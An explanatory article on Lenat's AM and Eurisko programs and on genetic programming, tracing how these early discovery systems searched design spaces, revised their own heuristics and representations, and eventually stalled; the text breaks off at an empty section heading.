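# Eurisko and genetic programming as early self-improving design systems

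## Automated design as search, and three levels of self-improvement

Eurisko and genetic programming are two early methods of getting a computer to invent things. Eurisko was a program that the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It worked on problems in areas including mathematics, wargames and microchip design, and it also looked for better rules for solving them. Genetic programming, which John Koza developed from the late 1980s, produces computer programs and other designs by selecting the better candidates and combining parts of them, two at a time, to make new ones.

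Lenat won a national wargame tournament in 1981 and again in 1982 with fleets that he and Eurisko had designed together, and Koza's group used genetic programming to produce circuits that other engineers had already patented. Both methods eventually stalled. The programs kept running but stopped producing useful discoveries. Eurisko was a direct attempt at a machine that improves its own way of inventing, and researchers later tried to turn genetic programming into one, so the two stalls bear on the prospects of such machines.

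Lenat (1950–2023) earned his doctorate at Stanford in 1976 with AM, the Automated Mathematician, a program that proposed mathematical concepts and conjectures. He conceived Eurisko (Greek for "I discover") as its successor that year and worked on it at Carnegie Mellon and then at Stanford. In 1984 he moved to a research consortium in Texas to build Cyc, a very large hand-written store of everyday knowledge, and he worked on it for the rest of his life.

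Koza, born in 1944, earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of Michigan in 1972. He then co-founded Scientific Games, which supplied scratch-off tickets to American state lotteries, and later taught at Stanford as a consulting professor. His book *Genetic Programming* came out in 1992.

### Design as search

Lenat and Koza both treated design as a search through possible designs. Suppose an engineer wants a low-pass filter, a circuit that lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. She has resistors, capacitors and coils, each in ten standard values, which makes thirty building blocks. She can put each component either in the line, where the signal has to pass through it, or between the line and ground, where it drains part of the signal away. Every position in the circuit therefore offers 60 choices, and a filter with n components has 60ⁿ possible versions. The search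 space is the set of all designs that the given building blocks can express, and here it grows like this:

| Components | Candidate designs | Time to test all, at a thousandth of a second each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 million | 3.6 hours |
| 6 | 47 billion | 18 months |
| 10 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 19 million years |

Some of these circuits are duplicates, since two neighbouring components in the line can be swapped without any electrical effect, but leaving out the duplicates does not stop the growth. The space also contains no filters with transistors, so searching it will never find one.

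To search the space, a program needs operators, which are procedures that make new designs out of old ones. One operator might replace one component with another, and a second might join the front half of one filter to the back half of another. The program also needs an evaluator, which is a simulator, test or score that measures how good a candidate is. For the filter, the evaluator could simulate how much of the signal gets through at a hundred frequencies and add up the deviations from the engineer's specification.

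Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, described Eurisko's work on microchips as a loop of this kind. The program generated a new arrangement of materials, worked out how the device would behave, tried to match that behaviour to a function it already had on record, and rated the result.

The evaluator limits what a search can find as much as the building blocks do. In *EURISKO*, his 1983 account of the program, Lenat ruled out molecular genetics as a subject because a computer could propose experiments there but could not find out their results. Even a good simulator limits what a program can discover. Lenat wrote that a program that runs its experiments in a simulation of Newton's physics may rediscover Newton's laws but will not discover Einstein's.

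### Blind search and heuristics

Blind search tries candidates in order or at random, without judging which are promising. The table shows how quickly this becomes hopeless, and ten components is a small design. In the wargame, Lenat counted about 50 parameters per ship, roughly ten values per parameter, and up to 100 different ships in a fleet. A single ship therefore has something like 10⁵⁰ possible versions.

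A program can do better by starting from a design that works a little and changing one thing at a time. A four-component filter has only 236 neighbours that differ from it in one position (four positions, 59 alternatives each), and a simulator can test them all in a quarter of a second. The program keeps the best neighbour and repeats until it reaches a local maximum, a filter that any single change makes worse, even though much better filters exist several changes away.

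A heuristic is a rule of thumb that suggests, prunes or judges steps in a search without guaranteeing success. For the low-pass filter, an obvious textbook heuristic is to alternate coils in the line with capacitors to ground. With ten values for each component, this reduces the number of possible ten-component filters from 6 × 10¹⁷ to about 2 × 10¹⁰, which the simulator can test in under eight months. But the rule also excludes every filter with a resistor, including any that might have suited the engineer better. It would also do harm if she later designed a high-pass filter, which needs the opposite arrangement.

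In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1982) argued that a heuristic needs a condition as well as an action. "Combine two operations and study the result" gives no guidance because it applies everywhere, and Lenat called such a rule an explosive. A usable version specifies when to combine them, for instance when the outputs of one overlap heavily with the inputs of the other. He thought heuristics work because the world is fairly continuous, so what helped in one situation tends to help in similar ones. Outside its proper range, the same rule can mislead. Drawing a diagram is an excellent way to guess whether a conjecture in geometry is true, but a bad way in topology, where the picture nearly always has properties that the conjecture does not assume.

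The hit rate, the share of newly generated candidates that turn out to be useful, measures how much guidance a program has. Lenat estimated that AM's area of mathematics held about 10⁴⁰ legal definitions (some twenty blanks, with a hundred concepts to choose from for each), hardly any of them interesting. Yet almost half the concepts that AM's heuristics proposed were reasonable, at least early on. In Eurisko's microchip work, about one in 500 plausible candidates was an interesting device. Lenat thought this was about the right difficulty for the machines he had, because a rate of one in a billion would have put the job out of reach and a rate of one in five would have made the program unnecessary.

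### Representation

The hit rate depends on both the heuristics and the representation, the language in which designs or rules are written, because the representation determines what a small change produces. If the operators work on words, replacing "set" with "list" throughout "a set whose members are all sets" gives "a list whose members are all lists", a different and sensible idea. If they work on letters, "set" has 75 one-letter variants, and nearly all of them are either gibberish (sxt, sqt) or words that make the definition nonsensical (sit, pet).

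Lenat used this very concept to explain why AM had worked. AM stored each concept as a short test in the programming language Lisp. Slightly simplified, the test for a set of sets looks like this:

```
(AND (Set s) (EVERY s Set))
```

The test is true if s is a set and every member of s is a set. AM could replace Set with List and treat the new test as the definition of a new concept, without knowing what lists are for. This worked so often because Lisp has mathematical roots, so many useful mathematical ideas are short Lisp expressions, and a short expression is usually only one or two changes away from another useful one.

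In Eurisko's early versions, each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of Lisp code, one for the condition and one for the action, some of them more than a page long. When the program's operators changed such a block, they nearly always produced a useless or harmful heuristic. Over six years, Lenat broke the blocks into many small, labelled pieces, reducing the average piece from 60 lines of code to 3. The same operators then produced a high share of valuable heuristics. Ken Haase, an MIT researcher who later built his own discovery program, saw this as the main lesson of the effort. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) wrote that discovery programs need a close coupling between the form of their expressions and what the expressions mean.

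A program's hit rate depends on how well its operators, representation and subject fit together, so it can fall when the program moves to a new subject, even if the program itself doesn't change.

### Three levels of improvement

An automated designer can improve at three levels, and the filter problem has an example of each.

Level 1 is better designs. The program finds a filter that blocks high frequencies more sharply than the last one.

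At level 2 the program finds better rules for finding designs. After many trials it detects that the successful filters have coils in the line and capacitors to ground. It makes this pattern a heuristic and then wastes far fewer simulations.

At level 3, the program improves the means by which it finds rules, namely the representation in which rules are written, the operators that produce new rules, and the procedures that test them. Suppose the program begins to treat a coil and its neighbouring capacitor as one unit, a "section". It can then write a rule such as "if the cutoff is too gradual, add a section" as a short expression. The same rule was long in the old notation, so the program would have been unlikely to find it.

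These levels follow Lenat's general scheme for discovery programs. A program spends most of its time working on its subject. With a fixed set of heuristics, its discoveries gradually become rarer, and at some point it is worth stopping to look for new heuristics. When those also become hard to find, the program should change its representation. Lenat distinguished extending a representation from devising an entirely new one, and level 3 covers both.

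A recursive gain is an improvement to a system that makes its further improvements faster or more likely. Better designs alone cannot produce one. If a program tests n candidates an hour and a fraction h of them are useful, it makes n × h useful finds an hour, and designing a sharper filter changes neither number. A new rule can raise h, and better machinery can raise the speed at which new rules arrive. In a borderline case, a finished design goes back into the designer, as when the program adds a good filter to its building blocks or an engineer uses a new chip to run the search faster. The gain then comes from the change to the designer.

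Levels 2 and 3 make recursive gains possible but not certain. Suppose each new rule leads on average to r further useful rules. If r is below 1, one rule grows into a total of 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) rules, and then the process stops. The total is two rules at r = 0.5 and ten at r = 0.9. The process keeps going only if r stays at 1 or above, but Lenat expected good heuristics to become harder to find, which implies that r tends to fall.

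A system can produce better and better designs without becoming a better designer. One way to test whether the designer has improved is to discard the designs, keep only the new rules, and start again. Lenat reported an experiment close to this. One of Eurisko's heuristics was, roughly, "if an operation is only occasionally useful, try making more specialized versions of it". The heuristic was itself only occasionally useful, so Eurisko applied it to itself and produced 298 variants, of which 2 looked potentially useful. Most of the others did the same thing as the original in fewer situations, or had conditions so narrow that they would practically never apply, and 5 were harmful. Lenat then restarted the program from scratch, adding the four new heuristics that Eurisko had rated most highly. This time it produced 39 variants, again with 2 potentially useful ones, and took 9 minutes of processor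 time instead of 34.

The hit rate rose from 0.7 percent to about 5 percent, a real gain at level 2. But the number of useful rules did not rise, and the second run repeated the task that had produced the four heuristics, so it was a poor test of whether they would help elsewhere. Four harmful variants also remained, and Lenat would have had to write pruning rules by hand to remove them. Level 3 was harder still. Lenat had stored Eurisko's control procedures in a form that the program could edit, but he reported that its attempts to change them had always led to bugs.

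AM's rules never changed, and a program like that should be expected to stall sooner or later. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown blamed AM's limits on its inability to find new heuristics for the new fields it opened up. Standard genetic programming also keeps its operators fixed and improves only the designs. Eurisko could modify its own rules and representation, so its stall is more direct evidence about self-improvement than AM's, provided the cause was the method and not slow machines or Lenat's decision to move on.

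## The Automated Mathematician and its stall

AM started from a small stock of concepts about sets and lists, defined new concepts by altering and combining the old ones, and looked for patterns among them. It could not prove anything, but it reached the concept of prime numbers in about an hour of computing. After that, it found little of value.

### Concepts, rules and the agenda

As Lenat (1976) explained in his doctoral thesis, *AM*, the program began with 115 concepts, such as union, deletion and equality, but numbers were not among them. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots for its definition, known examples, generalizations and so on. One slot held its Worth, a rating from 0 to 1000. Most slots started empty. AM did nothing but fill them, which often meant defining a new concept with empty slots of its own.

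The program had 243 heuristics, a number Lenat usually rounded to 250. Some found entries for a concept's slots, for instance by checking whether known examples of a general concept also fit a narrower one. Others created concepts. For example, when some but not most examples of X were also examples of Y, one rule defined a concept for the things that were both. Still others proposed further work, such as generalizing X if it had very few examples. Lenat attached each rule to a concept, and the rule also applied to all the more specialized concepts below it. About half the rules (121) were attached to the most general concept, which covered all the others. Many concepts, such as inserting an element into a set, had no rules of their own.

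These rules suggested far more work than the computer could do, so AM kept an agenda, a list of tasks ranked by the reasons for doing them. Lenat's *AM article for AI Handbook* (1979) reproduces part of a run in which the task "fill in examples of Divisors-of" had three reasons: the concept had no examples yet, the related concept of multiplication had a high rating, and AM had only just defined Divisors-of. AM combined the ratings of each task's reasons into a priority and worked on the task with the highest priority. It also used the reasons to decide how much processor time to give the task, about 30 seconds on average.

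### From equal lists to prime numbers

AM's path to prime numbers began with a search for examples of equality. It tested random pairs of objects, and nearly every pair failed. The rule about rare concepts then added "generalize equality" to its agenda.

AM produced variants of a recursive Lisp test for equal lists. The original test treats two lists as equal if both are empty, or if their first elements are equal and their remainders are equal. Without the condition on the first elements, it becomes a test for equal length, because it checks only that both lists run out at the same time. Without the condition on the remainders, it checks only that the lists start with the same element. AM also produced some useless variants.

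It then applied an operation called CANONIZE to the pair "same size" and "equal". Given a strict test and a looser one, CANONIZE looks for a function f that converts one into the other, so that x and y have the same size exactly when f(x) equals f(y). AM found a function that replaces every element with the symbol T, so the lists (a b c) and (x y z) both become (T T T). AM made a concept of all the collections of T's, with (T T T) representing three, and Lenat renamed it "Numbers".

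Next, AM restricted its old operations to the new objects. Union became addition, since pooling (T T) and (T T T) gives five T's, and deleting an element became subtracting one. Multiplication came from a general operation that replaces each element of one collection with a copy of a second collection and pools the copies, so (T T) and (T T T) give six T's.

AM could multiply three numbers in two ways, as (xy)z or x(yz), and the answers always agreed. It therefore merged the two versions and let multiplication take a bag of numbers, which is a collection where order does not matter but repeats count. One of its heuristics was to examine the inverse of an interesting operation. The inverse of multiplication takes a number and returns every bag of numbers greater than 1 whose product is that number. For 12, the bags are (12), (2 6), (3 4) and (2 2 3), which are its factorings. AM combined this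 inverse with union and obtained a concept that the user renamed "Divisors".

A rule about extreme cases then led AM to numbers with very few divisors. Among the numbers it tried, none had zero divisors, only 1 had one divisor, 24 numbers had two, and 11 numbers had three. All eleven were perfect squares, and each of their square roots had exactly two divisors (49 has the divisors 1, 7 and 49, and 7 has 1 and 7). AM raised the ratings of the concepts involved, and the user typed an instruction to rename "Numbers-with-2-divisors" as "Primes". Later AM restricted the factorings to bags of primes and found exactly one such bag for each number it checked. AM could only conjecture this result, the unique factorization theorem.

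Lenat concluded in 1983 that AM's discovery of arithmetic had little significance, because AM already had the concept of a bag, which is the natural way to represent the inputs of arithmetic.

### What a run produced

The thesis chapter *Results* (1976) lists, task by task, what Lenat thought was perhaps AM's best run. A typical run carried out about 200 tasks in an hour of processor time and ended with some 300 concepts, including the original 115. Lenat estimated that 25 of the new ones were winners, 100 were acceptable and 60 were losers. In *Evaluating AM* (1978), another version of his evaluation, he counted about 200 new concepts, of which 130 were acceptable, meaning a human mathematician might have considered them, and about two dozen were significant. By those counts, around 65 percent of the new concepts were acceptable and 12 percent were significant, though Lenat later estimated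 the acceptable share at closer to half.

AM produced two ideas that were new to Lenat. One was a number with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12. AM found a regularity in the prime factors of these numbers, and Lenat worked out a small theory about them by hand. He then learned that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined them in 1915 and found the same regularity. The other was a geometrical use of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It implies that any angle up to 180 degrees is within one degree of the sum of two angles that each measure a prime number of degrees (with 0 and 1 also allowed).

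AM's failed concepts were very bad. It combined the equality test with set insertion to make an operation that compares its first two inputs and inserts the answer into the third, so {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6} give {False,5,6}. It composed the operation Compose with itself, composed the result with itself, and spent about twenty tasks near the end of the listed run on the useless products. AM also failed to develop some good ideas. It defined exponentiation, for example, but found nothing worth pursuing when it checked examples.

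Lenat altered the program in several ways to find out how much the ranking of tasks mattered.

| Change to AM | Effect on the time needed per major discovery |
|---|---|
| All starting concepts given a Worth of 200 | About 3 times as long, with the delay shrinking during the run |
| Every concept, old or new, held at a Worth of 200 | About 5 times as long, with the delay growing |
| Next task chosen at random from the top 20 or so | About 3 times as long |
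| Top task and a random task taken alternately | Less than twice as long |
| Next task chosen at random from the whole agenda, no task discarded, all starting Worths at 200 | At least 100 times as long |

AM needed a ranking, but a rough one was evidently enough. The starting concepts could matter more than the ratings. When Lenat removed Equality, AM never reached the concept of number.

He also gave the program about twenty concepts from plane geometry. The general heuristics worked there too, and AM arrived at parallel lines, congruent triangles and similar triangles. It got no further than this first layer of new concepts, whereas in the original run it had advanced two layers, from sets to numbers and then to divisibility.

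### Why the discoveries dried up

AM's runs ended when it filled the computer's memory, so hardware played some part in the stall. Lenat did not think hardware was the main cause, because the program's performance was already getting worse by then.

Lenat first blamed the heuristics. AM could define Numbers but not write rules about them, so every new concept had only the rules it inherited from more general ones. As the concepts moved further from the ones AM started with, the inherited rules became less specific, until AM was studying numbers with rules about objects in general. This explanation fits the geometry run, where AM again had good rules for the first step and none for the second.

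By 1983, Lenat had added an explanation about the notation. He now thought that AM had been searching a space of small Lisp programs. While the programs were as short as the test for a set of sets, almost any change produced something a mathematician could make sense of. For example, replacing "EVERY" with "SOME" in that test gives the concept of a set with at least one set as a member.

As AM built new concepts on earlier ones, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. In a program that long, the parts depend on each other, so changing one usually contradicts another or makes no interesting difference. With a hundred concepts to choose from, each extra blank in a definition also multiplies the possible versions by a hundred. The share of useful versions can stay level only if the number of useful concepts grows as fast, which nobody would expect in mathematics. AM's unchanged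 operators therefore found less and less. Lenat later wrote that AM's success seemed "much more like a fluke".

The program needed new heuristics if its rules caused the stall, or new building blocks that would make the later definitions short again if its notation did. Adding such building blocks is an improvement at level 3. Lenat also listed as options new operators, which he thought would rarely turn up, and a human expert to steer the program. He began with the heuristics in 1976 and did not consider changing the notation until 1979.

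### The dispute over what AM had done

In 1984 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed a critique of AM by two British computer scientists, followed directly by a paper from Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown. The critique, also titled *AM* (Ritchie and Hanna, 1984), argued that researchers in the field built impressive programs without clearly stating the theory the programs embodied, so others had nothing firm to build on. It used AM as an example, calling its performance impressive but its techniques obscure.

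Lenat accepted most of the detailed complaints. The thesis prints 243 rules, but he had often written several of them as one block of Lisp, so the program contained about 150, some very large. The printed versions also omitted some of the rules' conditions. He had moved the task-proposing rules around from month to month, and the program ran all of them at once whenever the priority of its top task fell below a threshold. Lenat maintained that the control structure was as he had described it and that the complications were in the rules.

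Lenat's thesis credits AM's success to its heuristics. In *Evaluating AM*, he proposed recording each heuristic's use and its results, but he could not easily do this because the heuristics were so interwoven in the code. He therefore had no measurement of which heuristics were responsible for the discoveries.

The user's part is unclear as well. *Results* describes the best run as one without any help from the user, yet the list of tasks in the same chapter shows that the user gave AM three algorithms, for square roots, factorings and divisors. The list also leaves it unclear whether AM found Goldbach's conjecture. AM looked at all the bags of numbers that add up to a given even number and noticed that at least one bag always consisted of primes. The user named this "Goldbach's conjecture", but the list does not limit the bags to two primes. Without that limit the statement is trivial, since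 every even number is a sum of 2s. A footnote to a later task mentions sums of two primes, so AM may have found the real conjecture, but the published account doesn't make this clear.

Another worry is that Lenat unintentionally built the discoveries into the rules. He said that, to avoid this, he had refused to add any rule that would lead to only one discovery. His best evidence is that rules worked repeatedly. The heuristics that led AM to unique factorization through multiplication also led it to its version of Goldbach's conjecture through addition, and the general rules carried over to geometry. But CANONIZE, the step that all the number theory depended on, worked only once.

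Lenat and Brown's paper mainly offered a new explanation, centred on notation, of why AM had worked, and did less to defend the thesis. They also asked where the meaning of a machine's discoveries lies. In AM's case, much of it came from the reader. Lenat called a collection of T's a number, for example, but nothing in the program depended on that name.

The new account matches the critics' in one respect. If much of AM's power came from writing and testing small Lisp programs, then the 243 rules in plain English did not fully describe the method. Neither paper settled how much of that power came from the rules and how much from Lisp. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, later called AM a methodological failure because it had produced interesting and novel behaviour, but nobody had run the follow-up studies that could explain its successes and failures.

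### Haase's closure requirement

Haase came closest to such a study by rebuilding the program. The first version of his discovery program, Cyrano, closely followed Lenat's descriptions of AM and Eurisko, and he redesigned it when he saw where they fell short. Haase thought the explanation from Lisp was correct but incomplete. By his count, multiplication was only one step from AM's starting definitions and the divisors operation five, so even an exhaustive search would eventually have found them. He was more impressed that AM had defined numbers, because this gave it a new vocabulary for everything that followed.

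Haase's argument starts from a limit on any fixed vocabulary. A program that combines 115 concepts two at a time has only about 13,000 ordered pairs to try for each way of combining them, and it will exhaust them. To go further, it has to combine its own results, which is possible only if they are in a form its rules can handle. He called this requirement closure.

Many of AM's heuristics could be applied to their own results. The rule about overlapping concepts, for example, took two concepts and returned a third, which could go back into the same rule. CANONIZE could not be reused this way. It recognized only a few ways in which lists differ, such as having elements changed, reordered, added or removed. It could not find many other useful groupings of numbers, such as grouping by remainder after division by 7. Its first success turned every element into a T, which left hardly any differences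 for it to work on and made it obsolete.

Cyrano replaced CANONIZE with a procedure that sorts objects into explicit classes. AM turned every five-element list into five T's, whereas Cyrano defined the class of all five-element lists. Operations carry over to the classes automatically. Joining a two-element list to a three-element list always gives a five-element list, so joining lists becomes addition. The classes are themselves concepts, so the same procedure can sort them again. Haase expected this to lead to remainder arithmetic and perhaps to fractions, as classes of pairs of numbers, but Cyrano had not got that far when he described it in 1987. The case for closure therefore rested on AM's single use of CANONIZE and the argument about vocabularies, not on a program that had continued past the point where AM stopped.

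Closure guarantees that a program can continue, but not that its later results will be good. Haase expected a discovery program's search to become less productive as its vocabulary grew, even with closure, so the program would eventually have to revise its own heuristics. Lenat had reached the same conclusion from AM's stall in 1976, and Eurisko was his attempt to build such a program.

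## How Eurisko represented and changed its own rules

In 1976 Lenat expected Eurisko to be a modest extension of AM. AM's heuristics could already explore sets and numbers, and Lenat and Brown recalled that adding heuristics as another field seemed straightforward. Eurisko would define new rules, test them and keep the good ones, as AM had done with mathematical concepts. The early attempts failed, mainly because of how the program represented its rules.

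### Units and slots

Eurisko stored nearly everything it worked with as a unit, a record made up of slots, as in AM. AM's records covered only mathematical concepts and had a fixed set of slots. Eurisko also had units for weapons, transistors, heuristics, some of its own Lisp functions and the people who used it. The unit for the energy gun, a weapon in the wargame, had 19 slots, of which these are ten:

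```
Name:              EnergyGun
IsA:               (DefensiveWeaponType OffensiveWeaponType PhysGameObj)
DefendsAs:         (BeamDefense)
Rarity:            (0.11 1 9)
Worth:             100
InitialWorth:      500
MyWorth:           400
MyInitialWorth:    500
MyCreator:         DLenat
MyModeOfCreation:  (EDIT NucMissile)
```

Most slots contain the names of other units. If Lenat added a fact to the unit for weapon types, it also applied to the energy gun, without a change to the gun's own unit. The numbers under Rarity mean that Eurisko had examined nine weapons and found one energy gun among them. The last slot records that Lenat made the unit by copying the one for nuclear missiles and editing it.

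The prefix "My" marks facts about the unit as a piece of data, not about the gun. MyCreator is the person who typed in the unit, whereas a slot called Creator would name the gun's inventor. Worth and MyWorth differ in the same way, and both started at 500, on the same scale as AM's ratings. Worth rates how useful energy guns are on a ship. It fell to 100 because dozens of simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to make them harmless. MyWorth rates how useful the unit is to Eurisko's own research. It fell to 400 because the program had spent time comparing the energy gun with other weapons and learned little.

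Each kind of slot also had its own unit. The unit for IsA, which Lenat created in April 1979, recorded that any unit could have an IsA slot and that the inverse of IsA was a slot called Examples. When Eurisko listed the energy gun as a weapon type, it could therefore add the gun to the examples of weapon types automatically. Because each kind of slot was a unit, the program could create new kinds of slots the same way it created any other concept. Rules used a slot's value without specifying whether the program stored or computed it, so Eurisko could change what it stored without breaking its rules.

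Russell Greiner, a Stanford graduate student, helped build the language underlying Eurisko. In *Overview of EURISKO* (1981), he explained that essentially every part of the program had the same form as the facts about a subject, and that the same editing functions worked on both. He wrote that the user still made almost all the significant changes at that time.

### Topics, tasks and rules

AM had a single agenda, while Eurisko had a separate one for each topic. Eurisko started with eight topics, including games, number theory and device physics. Lenat wanted the program to stay with a topic for a while, because research in a field often slows down and then revives after a lucky find. A program that left each field at the first lull would make only superficial discoveries in many fields.

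To place a new task, Eurisko moved from the task's concept to more and more general ones until it reached a topic. A task about palindromic numbers went on the agendas of both number theory and aesthetics. Eurisko's rules could also change the topics. One rule split any agenda that had more than four times as many tasks as the average, and others merged an agenda that had become too small into a more general one. In one run, Eurisko separated the wargame from the other games, then merged them again days later when it had run out of things to try in the wargame.

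Eurisko ran as three nested loops, which chose a topic, then a task from that topic's agenda, then a heuristic that might help with the task. Each loop selected an item, carried it out, and analyzed what happened in a post-mortem. Eurisko usually worked on a topic for minutes or hours of processor time, rarely for days, while a single heuristic was supposed to take about a minute.

Lenat and colleagues printed a task from the microchip work. The task was to find out how Device-817 behaved electrically, and it had a priority of 743. Its three reasons were that the device was new and needed data, that it was taking up a lot of memory and might turn out to be worthless, and that a larger device containing it needed the result.

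Before starting the top task, Eurisko rechecked the reasons for it, since they could have gone out of date. Rechecking almost never raised a task's rating, so if the task still ranked above the next one, the program could start without rechecking the rest. It then gathered the relevant heuristics, as AM had done, and chose a way of running them. When time was short, for instance, it checked early whether there was time to run each rule. For an impatient user, it printed results before doing the remaining work.

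In the post-mortem of a task, Eurisko recorded how many rules had succeeded and how much time and memory they had used. If the task had failed, Eurisko usually put it back on the agenda with new tasks that might help it succeed. The post-mortem of a single heuristic was simple bookkeeping that gave the program a history of each of its rules.

Lenat stored the loop as a unit so that Eurisko could improve it. Eurisko's attempts only caused bugs, but storing the loop this way had other benefits. Eurisko kept the average running time of each function, so it could detect a probable infinite loop. Each rule was supposed to have a quick test of whether it might be relevant and a slower test of whether it was. Eurisko made many new rules whose first test took longer than the second, and the running times allowed it to find and correct them.

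### A heuristic as a unit

In 1980 Lenat used this form to write out AM's rule about rare concepts, which had started AM on the path from equality to numbers. A "predicate" here is a test that returns true or false.

| Slot | Entry (shortened) |
|---|---|
| If potentially relevant | The program has just finished a task about a predicate P |
| If truly relevant | P is true less than 5 percent as often as the average predicate |
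| If resources available | At least 10 seconds of processor time and 300 memory cells |
| Then add task | Look for generalizations of P |
| Then modify slots | Lower the Worth of P by 10 percent and of its specializations by 50 percent; raise that of its generalizations by 20 percent |
| Good example | Equality of sets became "same length" |
| Bad example | Equality of sets became "same first element" |
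| Worth | 600 |
| Average time | 9.4 seconds |

Eurisko represents a heuristic as a unit with a Worth, examples, generalizations and a history, as it does a weapon or a number. A rule that changes a unit's Worth or looks for specialized versions of the unit can therefore work on a heuristic without special machinery.

For this reason Lenat decided not to separate meta-heuristics, meaning rules about rules, from ordinary ones. Eurisko later defined the category anyway, and kept it because its records showed that these rules usually took much longer to run on other rules than on ordinary concepts. Lenat thought this made sense in hindsight, because testing a new rule may require creating and testing a dozen new concepts.

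### Heuristics applied to heuristics

One of Eurisko's rules was, in short, "if F is sometimes useful but sometimes just takes a lot of time, look for specializations of F". F could be a mathematical operation, such as composing two functions. Composition had led AM to some of its best and worst ideas, so it was worth trying narrower operations, like composing a function with itself.

F could also be the rule itself, as in the experiment with the 298 variants. One useful rule this produced was, roughly, "if F is sometimes useful but usually just takes a lot of time, look for extreme specializations of F". In the condition, "sometimes" became "usually", and the action now calls for extreme specializations. These small changes fit together, because something that fails most of the time probably needs a severe restriction.

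*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes another rule that replaced itself. The rule applied when a normally unimportant slot of some unit turned out to matter more than a normally important one. It made a new version of the unit with the contents of the unimportant slot moved to the important one. For example, if the things that fail a definition are more interesting than the things that meet it, the program should define a concept for the failures.

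The check for available time is usually a minor part of a heuristic, but this heuristic was so slow that the check mattered a lot. When applied to itself, the heuristic produced a version whose first test of relevance included "there is plenty of processor time". The new version's Worth rose and the original's fell, until Eurisko archived the original.

The same paper describes a template for making rules. If two slots of a unit can hold the same kind of value, the template creates a heuristic for studying cases where the two values are equal. From the unit for functions, Eurisko obtained three heuristics in this way:

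- Study f(x, x), where both inputs are the same. This turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring.
- Study the values of x for which f(x) = x.
- Take more interest in a function whose inputs and outputs come from the same set.

These are good rules, but Lenat had already written two of them by hand for AM, the ones about equal inputs and about matching sets. The template is evidence that one general rule can generate several good specific ones, but weaker evidence that Eurisko could go beyond what its author knew.

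Eurisko could also learn from a bad change. A heuristic called H12 had worked many times, so another rule proposed generalizing it. H12's quick test of relevance was a list of conditions joined by AND, and Eurisko replaced the AND with OR. The new version passed the quick test much more often, but it was relevant no more often than the old one and ran no faster. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in the condition of a heuristic, and another was never to generalize the quick test.

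Most of these prohibitions were probably too broad, so Eurisko followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. It kept the rule about AND and OR and a variant of the rule about the quick test. These are small improvements at level 3, because they made the search for rules less wasteful. Lenat reported that a surprising fraction of Eurisko's attempts to generalize heuristics led to rules that behaved just like the originals.

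### From page-long blocks to small slots

Eurisko could not successfully change its own heuristics while each one consisted of two large blocks of Lisp, one in an IF slot and one in a THEN slot. Its operators worked well on pieces about two lines long. In a page-long block, the program had no information about the purpose of any single line, and changing one line was likely to conflict with the others.

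Lenat solved the problem by looking for code that the blocks had in common. Many rules, for example, ended by printing a message. He created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint, deleted the print commands from the THEN blocks, and put only the part that differed between rules into the new slot. The shared code went into the slot's definition. He did the same for other types of test and action until no heuristic had a plain IF or THEN slot, and the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3.

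Each piece was short and now had a known purpose. The commands in the ThenDefineNewConcepts slot, for instance, created units, typically by copying and modifying an existing one, and were expected to take about 10 seconds per new unit. Lenat wrote that with this information Eurisko could make meaningful changes almost all the time, while it almost never could with a large block of unfamiliar Lisp. A meaningful rule was not necessarily useful, as the 298 variants show.

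With enough kinds of slot, a single entry could express a whole heuristic. In an example Lenat gave from 1980, the slot DefinedUsing listed the concepts from which the program had built a new concept. Another slot listed the concepts to which the new concept had turned out to have interesting connections. For prime numbers, "divisors" appeared in both slots, and several other concepts had the same kind of overlap. An existing heuristic that looked for such patterns added a note to the unit for DefinedUsing that its entries probably belonged in the other slot too. From then on, whenever the program built a new concept from an existing one, it looked for conjectures connecting the two. Lenat needed two full IF/THEN rules to express the same advice in the old notation.

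### The slots that Eurisko proposed

Lenat defined most of the early slots by hand. He thought Eurisko would eventually have to define new slots itself, because otherwise its rules would become long and fragile again in each new field. One heuristic split any kind of slot whose average number of entries was three times the average for all kinds. Another suggested ways to divide the entries, such as by their form or use.

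When Eurisko began to work on microchips, its Parts slot soon held dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries per device. Eurisko divided it by type into slots for gates, doped regions (pieces of silicon with impurities that make them conduct), channels, wires and so on. The Terminals slot, which listed the points where a signal enters or leaves a device, also became too full. Eurisko split it into one slot for terminals that must be inputs and another for sets of terminals of which exactly one must be an input. Device-817 had two regions that could each serve as the input, but not both at once, and the second slot recorded this in one entry.

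Lenat and colleagues also followed a heuristic, H65, through three such changes. H65 advised simulating the thermal motion of the charges in any physical device being simulated. At first, its relevance test included a check that the current task was simulating a physical device. Many other heuristics had a similar check, so Eurisko created the slot IfSimulating, and H65 needed only the entry "PhysicalDevice" there. Eurisko rebuilt the code from that entry when it had to run the check.

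Eurisko then found that many conditions computed a set of objects to examine and saved it under the name SpaceToUse. It made a slot that contained only the expression for the set. Finally, because many of these expressions picked out the members of one set that belonged to a certain type, it made a slot that contained only the names of the set and the type. For H65, the effect of these last two steps was:

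```
Before:  (Setq SpaceToUse
           (TheSubsetOf (Parts dev) (WhichAre 'SolidStateMaterials)))
After:   (Parts SolidStateMaterials)
```

It is not certain how much of this Eurisko did alone. The microchip paper credits the program with the IfSimulating slot, but Lenat's account of the wargame lists it among 146 units that he added by hand. Both could be true if Eurisko proposed the slot and Lenat typed it in. The microchip paper calls the creation of new slots "automatic and semi-automatic".

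Lenat wrote that Eurisko defined, on average, one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. The ratio evidently varied, since about 500 hours of work on mathematics produced 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot, four of which only heuristics could have. All of these slots extended the existing notation. Lenat hoped that heuristics could one day guide a program to entirely new notations, but he did not think anyone had enough experience yet to write them.

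### Why the successes were mostly new conditions

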